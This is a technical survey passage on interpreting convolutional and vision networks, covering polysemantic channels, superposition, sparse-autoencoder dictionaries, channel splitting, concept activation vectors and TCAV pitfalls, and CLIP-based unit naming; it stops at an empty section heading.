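Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Such polysemantic channels have two common explanations, which have different implications for what a user should interpret instead.

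One explanation for polysemantic channels is that the features don't line up with the channels. Suppose a layer has two channels and two features, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other but at 45° to the channel axes. Each channel responds to both features, and rotating the axes by 45° separates them completely. The random rotation of AlexNet presumably created many polysemantic axes in this way without adding any features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore warn against treating polysemantic units as proof of superposition, the other explanation.

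According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has channels, so their directions have to overlap and no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, use an example with two channels and three features. Call the features "clock", "cauliflower" and "wheel", and give them directions 120° apart:

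clock = (0, 1), cauliflower = (0.87, −0.5), wheel = (−0.87, −0.5).

The layer's activations, taken before the ReLU so that they can be negative, are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The first channel carries two features and the second carries all three. The readout for a feature is the dot product of the activations with its direction, with negative results set to zero.

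| True strengths (clock, cauliflower, wheel) | Activations of the two channels | Strengths read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.87, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.17, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the overlap produces negative values for the other two, and these disappear. When all three are present, they interfere, and if they are equally strong, the layer looks the same as when none are present. So superposition works only when features rarely occur together. If each of the three appears independently at 1% of positions, a position with a clock has only a 2% chance of containing either of the others.

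Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves error bounds for such networks, confirming some of these findings.

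How far this applies to real CNNs is uncertain, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that it may. They widened AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 channels and found many more unique detectors, as one would expect if concepts had been sharing channels. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more. But they also replaced the layers after the fifth, which may account for some of the change.

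### Learning a dictionary

If features overlap, the user needs a set of directions that is larger than the number of channels. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe four ways to learn a set of directions as versions of one problem. Collect the activations in a table A with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. Then find a dictionary D, whose rows are directions, and a table of codes Z, which gives the strength of every direction at every position, to minimise

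‖A − ZD‖².

This is the squared error left after rebuilding the activations from the dictionary. The methods differ in their constraints on Z and D.

| Method | Constraint | Assumption about the layer |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each row of Z selects exactly one direction | Each position contains one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions are at right angles | There are no more concepts than channels |
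| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Z and D contain no negative numbers | Concepts add up and never cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes Z, and few entries in each row are non-zero | There are many concepts, but few at any one position |

Single channels are the trivial case in which the dictionary is the identity matrix and the reconstruction error is zero. Unlike a dictionary, a CAV doesn't have to reconstruct the activations. Dictionary directions also have only one weight per channel, so the same direction applies at every position, which isn't true of the CAVs described earlier.

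The clock example shows how much the assumptions matter. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, and occur one at a time, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction. PCA's choice of axes is then arbitrary, and it can never return three axes. K-means finds all three features but cannot represent a position where two occur together. NMF cannot represent the negative activations. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct every one-feature position perfectly.

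A typical sparse autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Dᵀz + c,

where a is the activations at one position, E is a learned matrix, and b and c are learned constants. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The second term is the sum of the codes, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. In the TopK variant, the network keeps only the k largest codes and needs no penalty. Fel and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders rebuild the activations of large vision models better than forms of NMF that allow negative activations, at the same level of sparsity.

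### Curve detectors that single channels had hidden

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, has well-studied channels that each respond to curves of one orientation, but some orientations seemed to have no detector. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many dictionary features as the layer had channels. Gorton tested the features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known channels, and others responded to the missing orientations, which the network represents in combinations of channels.

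Another channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the choice of λ partly determines which features a user finds, and there is no obvious way to choose λ from the network itself.

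Gorton presents these results as examples and does not measure how common they are. InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and two of the autoencoders covered only one branch each. Later experiments on a whole layer showed that many features are spread over several branches, with at most about 80% of a feature's positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Single-branch dictionaries therefore miss some features.

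Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers in the later part of the network, using the TopK variant with 32 active features per position and dictionaries 16 times as large as the layer, partly to reduce the number of "dead" features that never activate. In two of the layers, features concentrated in the 5×5 branch often responded to animals in a particular pose or on one side of the picture, while those in later layers tended to respond to particular species. Many colour features relied on a 1×1 branch. "Concentrated" is a loose term here, since features for animal parts in one layer had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch. Bozoukov also trained only on the ten strongest positions in each image, which rarely include background, so animals may take up a larger share of the dictionaries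 than of the layers themselves.

### What changes when the dictionary is trained again

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same activations, matched the directions of each pair of dictionaries one to one as well as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matches. A result of 1 means identical dictionaries. These are the figures for DINOv2, a vision transformer:

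| Method | Variance rebuilt | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Sparse autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |

Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability of about 0.5 means half the concepts survive and half are new. But the average would be the same if every direction had turned by 60°. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined features one by one in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a language model. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between, which supports Fel and colleagues' reading.

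Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower frequency. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they spanned much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs divide up the same region differently. These findings remain to be tested in image models, but they suggest that a feature found in only one run is a poor choice of unit, even if its pictures look coherent.

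Dictionary size also matters. A larger dictionary can split a feature into several narrower ones, which Shi and colleagues list as a known failure of sparse autoencoders. To measure how well dictionaries for a ResNet contained the directions that its final layer uses to compute class scores, Fel and colleagues found the closest dictionary direction for each class and averaged the similarities. The average rose from 0.23 with 512 directions to 0.33 with about 8,000, but fell to 0.30 with 16,000. Adding directions to an existing dictionary cannot lower this score, so the larger dictionary must have lost some of the directions in the smaller one.

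### Whether the features are the network's own

When a dictionary reconstructs 89.5% of the variance, the network may still be using some of the rest. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) replaced DINOv2's final activations with reconstructed ones, and classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.2% with a TopK autoencoder. A JumpReLU variant reconstructed 99.97% of the variance and lost almost no accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original units.

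Even low reconstruction error would not show that an autoencoder had found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK, the best known of the three, recovering only 3.

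In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types rebuilt 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the total error, so training to reduce that error does little to recover them. Those features may be the ones that matter to a user who wants to know whether a medical classifier relies on an unusual artefact.

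Cui and colleagues studied autoencoders without a penalty. They proved that if the true features are so sparse that two are almost never present together, the best possible autoencoder recovers them exactly and, with the right dictionary size, is unique. If the features are less sparse and overlap like the triangle in the clock example, the true directions are still among the best solutions, but the strengths are wrong. In the third row of that example, all three directions are correct, but the clock shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3 and the other two vanish. Shi and colleagues note that decoders searching for the sparsest explanation of the activations can do better than a single layer of weights. Cui and colleagues instead give less weight in training to the more polysemantic channels, which made the learned features more interpretable in their experiments.

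The proof describes the best autoencoder, but the artificial data show that training may not find it. Users can't check either result on real activations because nobody knows the true features, and the usual substitute measures are poor. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders for language models with some parts of each autoencoder fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and worked equally well for editing the model's behaviour. In one version, the autoencoder's directions were not fully random, since each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. Even so, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

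*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common quality measures for autoencoders on vision transformers, including reconstruction, sparsity and similarity between directions. The measures did not correlate with each other or with a test of how well a written description predicts where a feature activates.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

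Fel and colleagues propose to stabilise the dictionary by keeping its directions close to real activations. They first reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means and put these in a table C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ,

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one, and Λ is a small correction. Each direction is thus nearly an average of activations that the network produces. On DINOv2 this "relaxed archetypal" autoencoder had a stability of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for the ordinary TopK type, and rebuilt 89.3% of the variance, almost as much.

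Some of the stability comes from the initialisation. In the code that Fel and colleagues print, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so two runs with the same centres start from the same dictionary. Stability also doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. The NMF variants were just as stable but missed much of the variance.

A test with known answers is more informative. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a dictionary feature that was active only when the object was present. With a ResNet, archetypal dictionaries were right about 96% of the time and ordinary TopK dictionaries about 82%. The second figure is worse than it sounds because, if all objects appear equally often, a feature that never activates is right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty. The improvement is therefore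 substantial, but the dictionaries had exactly as many directions as there were objects, and users of real networks don't know that number.

Gerasimov and colleagues' simpler remedy is to train several autoencoders, merge near-duplicate features, and build a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. The method requires extra training runs and can't recover a feature that every run misses.

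### Splitting the channels instead

One can also keep the channels and split the polysemantic ones. Hesse and colleagues assume that if a channel responds to clocks and cauliflowers, it does so through different channels in the layer before. They divide its inputs into those that matter mainly for clocks (A), those that matter mainly for cauliflowers (B), and the rest (S). One new channel receives A + S and another B + S, and a third receives S alone, which the network subtracts:

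(A + S) + (B + S) − S = A + B + S.

The two new channels sum to the original, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the split channels, images of the first concept activated the first new channel at 114% of the original strength and the second at −9%. Images of the second concept activated them at −21% and 125%. However, the method needs class labels to find the two concepts, and it selects only channels whose inputs differ clearly between two classes, which are the ones it is most likely to split well.

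Bağcı and colleagues removed the need for labels. Their method, DUNE, takes the positions where a unit is most active, calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, and groups positions with similar contributions. It then divides the incoming weights among one subunit per group so that the subunits add up to the original unit. On DINOv2, the images that most strongly activated each DUNE subunit were more alike than the equivalent images for any competing method. DUNE's coherence score was 64.9, compared with 36.2 for the original units and 56.9 for the best sparse autoencoder. When three language models judged coherence instead, Semi-NMF came first and DUNE second.

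DUNE reproduces the activations perfectly, but so would any division of the weights that adds up to the original, including a random one. Only the coherence scores, therefore, are evidence of whether the subunits are the right ones. The subunits are also active at most positions, sometimes with negative values, and several units can yield subunits for the same concept. So far the method applies only to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, which excludes the larger filters in most CNNs.

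Splitting also helps only when one channel serves several concepts. Because it works on one channel at a time, it cannot recover a concept that is spread over several channels, as InceptionV1's missing curve detectors were.

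## Finding a human concept in a layer

To train a concept activation vector (CAV), the user chooses a concept and supplies pictures of it, whereas a dictionary feature has to be interpreted after it is found. Any choice made in training can cause a CAV labelled "stripes" to represent something else, which is easy to overlook because the label was chosen in advance. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, note that researchers often scrutinise directions found without labels but rarely question CAVs.

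### The concept pictures

For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60, because accuracy stayed high beyond that number in the three networks they tested.

The classifier receives only pictures and labels, so anything the concept pictures have in common can end up in the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. They suggest sorting pictures this way to find biases in the concept pictures.

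Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a classifier can do on such by-products alone. In a late block of ResNet-50, they trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object, each with 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not. For "horse", for example, they then found 50 other pictures without horses that the classifier wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to tell these false positives from ordinary negatives. The second classifier had no horses in its training set. Classifiers trained this way recognised the original concepts in new pictures with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original classifiers and 50% for guessing.

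The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the false positives were pictures that scored high on the first vector. They may also include pictures of similar things, such as cows, whose activations resemble those of horses because the animals look alike. The experiment shows that good accuracy is weak evidence that a CAV represents its label, but for these reasons it doesn't prove that most of a typical CAV is spurious.

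*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a similar result for text models whose activations did not contain the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task in the data, a probe for the concept was right about 50% of the time, as it should be. The probe's accuracy rose as the correlation increased.

One possible repair is to subtract the unwanted part. If v is the CAV and w the false-positive vector, both of length one, the corrected vector is

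v − (v · w)w.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each vector for "car", and the images for the corrected vector contained much less road and vegetation. The subtraction also removes anything that cars and the false positives legitimately share. Adding the false positives to the negative pictures and retraining might work better, but the researchers did not compare the two methods.

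### The negative pictures

A CAV describes a difference between two sets of pictures, so its meaning depends on the negatives too. Suppose skin pictures come in three kinds, with regular blood vessels, irregular ones or none, and their average activations are r, i and n, three vectors of length one at right angles to each other. If a CAV is the difference between two averages, the choice of negatives has these effects:

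| Negative pictures | "Regular" vector | "Irregular" vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, a third of each kind | r − (r + i + n)/3 | i − (r + i + n)/3 | −0.5 |
| Only pictures without vessels | r − n | i − n | 0.5 |
| The opposite concept | r − i | i − r | −1 |

Every row uses the same network and concept pictures. With random negatives, "regular" partly means "not irregular". With vessel-free negatives, both vectors partly mean "has vessels". The last row uses what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, which removes whatever the two concepts have in common but can only show which of them matters more.

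The first row may explain a finding about colours. In a version of the artificial Elements dataset with three colours, Nicolson and colleagues found that the "red" vector pointed away from "green" and "blue". They suggest that the network has learned that an object can have only one colour. The effect was weaker with six colours. But the random negatives alone could produce this effect. For k equally common colours, the arithmetic above gives a similarity of −1/(k − 1), or −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six, even if the network represents each colour independently.

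### The classifier and the repeated runs

A CAV has far more weights than there are training pictures, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate the pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts. Many boundaries fit such data equally well, and the optimiser partly determines which one the user gets. Plain stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, another common optimiser, gives noticeably different vectors.

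A CAV also depends on the random negatives. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept pictures fixed and replaced the negatives 30 times. In ResNet-50, the ordinary CAVs for a single concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, which is an angle of 66°. FastCAV, which uses averages instead of a trained classifier, produced vectors with a similarity of 0.82. The accuracies were nearly the same, at 87% and 89%. FastCAV is stable partly because the average of the concept pictures never changes, and it would be just as stable if those pictures were badly chosen.

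Kim and colleagues repeat their runs to weed out meaningless vectors. In GoogLeNet, this removed a "dotted" vector that had a high TCAV score for "zebra". Nicolson and colleagues use 30 runs and compare the scores with those of CAVs trained to separate two random sets, rather than with 0.5. They require a p-value below 0.01.

Such tests can't detect a wrong label. Every run uses the same concept pictures, so if all the pictures of cars also show roads, every "car" vector partly represents "road", and the effect of "road" is consistent across runs. Significance also depends on how many runs the user chooses. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 30 runs, the average is 1.1 standard errors from 0.5, which is not significant. With 500 runs, it is 4.5 standard errors away and significant, although 0.52 is still practically neutral.

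### Red and triangles

Nicolson and colleagues call two concepts entangled when the vector for one also responds to the other. They trained separate networks on three versions of Elements that differed only in how closely red and triangles went together:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
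| 2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours | Slightly positive |
| 3 | All triangles are red, and nothing else is | Almost as high as between two "red" vectors |

They then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which by definition doesn't depend on colour. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to use red. They attribute the high score to entanglement.

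The perfect accuracy shows that the network can recognise triangles that aren't red, but it may still use red when it is present. Every red object in the second version is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle and never make a mistake. Images of red striped squares, which that version excludes but the generator can produce, would help settle this. If they raised the score for "striped triangles", the TCAV score for "red" would have been right.

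The source of the entanglement is also uncertain. In the second version of the dataset, the concept pictures for "red" show only red triangles, because the pictures contain only objects that can occur in the dataset. A classifier trained on them can't separate the colour from the shape, so the vectors could be entangled even if the network represented the two separately. Either way, the score for "red" doesn't measure the effect of colour alone.

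To detect entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues recommend measuring how similar the vectors of related concepts are and checking whether the results make sense. In ResNet-50, "sidewalk" was most similar to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The link to "hedge" is less obvious, but many of the pictures of hedges show them next to a path or road.

### Position in the picture

Because an ordinary CAV has separate weights for every position, it can mean "stripes on the left" when its label is just "stripes". To reveal this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the weights in the layer's original grid and calculate a spatial norm at each position:

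n(row, column) = √(sum over channels of v(row, column, channel)²).

If a position has two channels with weights of 3 and −3, the norm of the weights is about 4.2. Their average is zero, so a reader relying on the average would wrongly conclude that the position has no influence. A position where the norm is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

The norms were even across the grid when stripes could appear anywhere in the concept pictures, and high on the left when stripes appeared only there. But the even pattern was an average over 30 CAVs. Single CAVs had uneven patterns that changed with the random negatives, so a user who trains only one may get a CAV that weights some part of the picture more heavily by chance.

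Position-dependent CAVs can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAV for "stripes on the left" had a high score, while the score for "stripes on the right" was often indistinguishable from those of random vectors. We would expect these scores from a network that takes position into account.

If a concept's position in the image shouldn't matter, the user can give each channel a single weight that applies at every position. This reduces the CAV for a late ResNet-50 block from 100,352 weights to 2,048. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary CAVs for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. CAVs with shared weights relied on the corners much less, but they can't represent concepts defined by position, such as "dark corners".

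They also trained vectors with outlines of the objects, so that the positions contributing to the concept score had to match the object. For "car", the ordinary vector responded to wheels and road, while the one trained with outlines responded to shiny metal. By their measures, outlines and shared weights both generally brought vectors closer to their labels. But drawing outlines takes much more work than assigning labels, and a vector trained to match them may leave out context that the network does use.

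The effect on TCAV scores was modest. ResNet-50 distinguishes 117 breeds of dog, so a "dog" vector should raise the scores of those classes more than others. As expected, all the training methods gave scores of about 0.7 for dog breeds and mostly around 0.5 for other classes. In several late layers, however, the dog classes did not stand out.

### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to their skin-cancer network, a ResNet-50 retrained to detect melanoma. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it scores a random melanoma higher than a random other lesion 91% of the time. They tested twelve clinical concepts labelled by experts, such as irregular blood vessels. They also tested three possible confounders, which are features that may accompany a diagnosis in the data without being signs of disease. These were dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which they labelled themselves.

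With random negatives, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were 50 to 65% accurate, so some did no better than guessing. When the negatives were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. The classifiers for the confounders reached 80 to 90%.

The "absent" pictures may also be why vectors for opposite concepts resembled each other. "Regular vessels" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vessels" and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues attribute it to the shared negatives. The second row of the vessel example shows this effect, as both vectors partly represent "has vessels".

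The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. They mostly looked medically sensible, and the confounders were often not significant. But they don't justify the conclusions a clinician might reasonably draw, that the network uses a dermatologist's criteria and that it ignores rulers. A high score for "irregular vessels" might mean only that visible vessels of any kind raise the melanoma score, in which case the network could give false alarms on harmless lesions. The scores also looked much the same for the less accurate vectors as for the more accurate ones, so a clinician shown only the scores couldn't tell which to distrust.

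The confounder vectors were better, but their lack of significance was not reassuring either. The spatial norms for "dark borders" were high only along the top of the picture, which suggested a bias in the concept pictures. After Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the pictures, accuracy improved and the confounders became significant in more layers. The new results gave weak evidence that the network responds to dark corners, but the scores for "ruler" were contradictory. The network might still rely on rulers. To find out, a hospital would need another kind of test, such as covering the ruler and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

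A TCAV score is more convincing when other evidence supports it. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the model to give this feature less weight.

### How many random pictures are enough

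Even with well-chosen pictures, random sampling adds noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when the concept pictures stay fixed and the number of random pictures, N, grows. For CAVs from logistic regression, they proved that

√N (v_N − v_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance,

where v_N is the vector from N random pictures and v_∞ is its limit. The variance of the vector therefore falls as 1/N, and ten times as many random pictures reduce it to about a tenth. They proved similar results for other ways of computing CAVs. The proof assumes that a limit exists and establishes how fast the vector approaches it. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, the variance fell at roughly this rate for images, text and tables. The limit still depends on the concept pictures, so more random pictures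 can't correct a biased concept set.

In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, by contrast, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to borderline images, where the directional derivative is so close to zero that a slight change in the vector reverses the derivative's sign.

Suppose the derivative for one image is normally distributed across runs, with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The chance that it is positive is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If μ is exactly zero, the chance is 50% however large N is. If μ/σ is 0.05, the chance is 69% with 100 random pictures, 84% with 400 and almost 100% with 10,000. Unless many images have a mean derivative of exactly zero, a variance that seems to have levelled off at 300 pictures may still be falling slowly.

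Wenkmann and Garreau recommend computing a stable vector as one difference of averages, using as many random pictures as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance then falls in proportion to the number of runs.

### Replacing the count of signs

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to divide the pictures. Fewer pictures per run make each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. They prefer to train one vector on all the pictures and replace the count of signs with a smooth vote:

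vote = Φ(κS/τ),

where S is the image's directional derivative, τ is the standard deviation of S caused by sampling, and κ sets how sharp the vote is. The class score is the average vote. An image whose derivative is far from zero relative to the noise still contributes nearly 0 or 1, but a borderline image contributes about 0.5. A very large κ gives back the ordinary TCAV score.

They propose two values of κ. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the derivative would be positive without sampling noise, given normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the average vote equals the expected result of s separate runs, with no more variance than those runs would have. Their formulas give the following results for 400 pictures and a single image, either neutral (μ = 0) or clearly positive (μ/σ = 0.1):

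| Method | Neutral image: mean (standard deviation) | Positive image: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, count signs | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| Four vectors from 100 pictures each, average the signs | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.18) |
| One vector, smooth vote matched to four runs | 0.50 (0.20) | 0.84 (0.13) |
| One vector, κ = 1 | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.13) |

Dividing the pictures halves the noise for the neutral image, but it makes the score for the clearly positive image less decisive and more variable. In this model, the smooth vote is therefore better than separate runs, although the user has to estimate how much the vector varies.

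Schnoor and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of birds. Smoothing reduced the variance and hardly changed the ranking of concepts. The variance of the ordinary TCAV score kept falling as the number of pictures rose from 40 to 400, though more slowly than 1/N, which suggests that the plateau is not universal.

The same experiment shows the limits of reducing noise. Some attributes are more common in some species, so a vector trained on all the pictures together partly represents the species. Schnoor and colleagues compared it with a balanced vector, which gave each species equal weight, and the two could give considerably different scores. For some smoothed methods, the error relative to the balanced vector rose slightly as pictures were added, because less noise made the systematic difference more visible. A vote of 0.95 therefore applies to the vector learned from the pictures,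 which may not represent the labelled concept.

### Regions and non-linear concepts

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Suppose that, along some line in a layer, striped pictures lie at −2 and 2 and all others lie at 0. No single cut-off separates them, but the rule "more than 1 away from zero" does. Wenkmann and Garreau describe two methods for such cases. Concept activation regions, introduced by Crabbé and van der Schaar, use a classifier with a curved boundary to mark the part of the layer where the concept lies. Concept Gradient, by Bai and colleagues, represents the concept with a non-linear function.

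| Representation | What it can express | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | A concept that grows stronger in one direction | Concepts that form separate clusters or curve through the layer |
| Region | Concepts of almost any shape | A fixed direction to test, and speed with many random examples |
| Non-linear function | A concept whose direction differs between images | One vector to compare, inspect or subtract |

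If the function in the example is a², its slope is 4 at a = 2 and −4 at a = −2, so adding "stripedness" means increasing a for one picture and decreasing it for the other. One can still test the class score along each picture's own direction, but there is no single "striped" vector to compare with "red". Regions are as subject to sampling noise as vectors. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variability of regions also fell roughly as 1/N, but computing time grew with the square of the number of random examples for regions and linearly for vectors.

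Non-linear classifiers don't help when the concept pictures are biased. Straight boundaries already separated the training pictures for all 148 objects in ResNet-50, and a curved boundary can fit backgrounds such as roads and grass even more easily. Non-linear methods are more useful when a linear classifier fails on new pictures, as it did for many of the clinical concepts in the melanoma network. In that case, the layer may lack the concept, or may represent it in a form that no single direction can capture. A curved boundary that worked on new pictures would favour the second explanation, but 70 examples per concept may be too few to find one.

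## Naming and picturing what a unit responds to

One can also start with a unit, such as a channel or a dictionary feature, rather than a concept, and look for a name or picture that shows what the unit responds to. Network Dissection does this, but it can choose only among concepts that people have already labelled in its images. Newer methods avoid the labelling by using a second model that links images with words.

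### Picking a name from a list

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP, the model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The user supplies a set of unlabelled images and a list of possible names, by default the 20,000 most common English words. The method then takes three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image against every word, which gives a table with one column per word.
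2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records the average of the unit's map for each one.
3. The unit gets the word whose column best fits its activations.

The result depends heavily on how one measures the fit. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the right name is the name of the class. With cosine similarity, the method picked the right one of 1,000 class names for only 15.9% of the units, probably because images that hardly activate a unit had too much influence. Their preferred measure considers only the set B of images that activate the unit most:

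score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t).

The first term is high if CLIP assigns the word t a high probability for all the images in B. The second term subtracts how well t fits the top images of the layer's units in general, so that a vague word doesn't score highest for every unit. An image's degree of membership in B falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero after that. With this measure, accuracy rose to 95%.

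Hidden units have no official names to compare with, so Oikarinen and Weng rated the names their method gave to 500 random units. They considered 65.5% of the names a good match on average. The method named the units of five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. But it averages each unit's activation map, which discards where the unit is active and makes simple local patterns harder to name. It also can't name anything that CLIP doesn't recognise, which may rule out specialised images such as those in astronomy.

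The choice of images and words matters too. For the same output units, Oikarinen and Weng used a text model to measure how close the chosen names were to the class names, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Images | Possible names | Similarity to class names |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Concepts in Broden | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |
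| Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |

The network is the same in every row. Nobody knows whether the list contains the right name for a hidden unit, and the method returns the best match even if no word on the list fits.

### Writing a name from scratch

Other methods generate a description instead of choosing one. For MILAN (2022), people wrote captions for sets of images that strongly activate a unit, and a model learned to write similar captions for other units. Oikarinen and Weng found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too general or wrong.

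*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single guess with a loop. A language model proposes a name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the name's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The language model then receives the names tried so far with their scores and proposes another. The loop starts from ImageNet class names and runs for ten rounds. For one unit, early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop later reached "weightlifting", which scored higher. On average, the winning name was missing from the starting vocabulary for 25% of units.

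The loop favors whatever raises the score, so for a polysemantic unit it may find one meaning and never test the others. It also fails if the generator can't produce images of the concept, which is likely for medical scans.

### Combinations and absences

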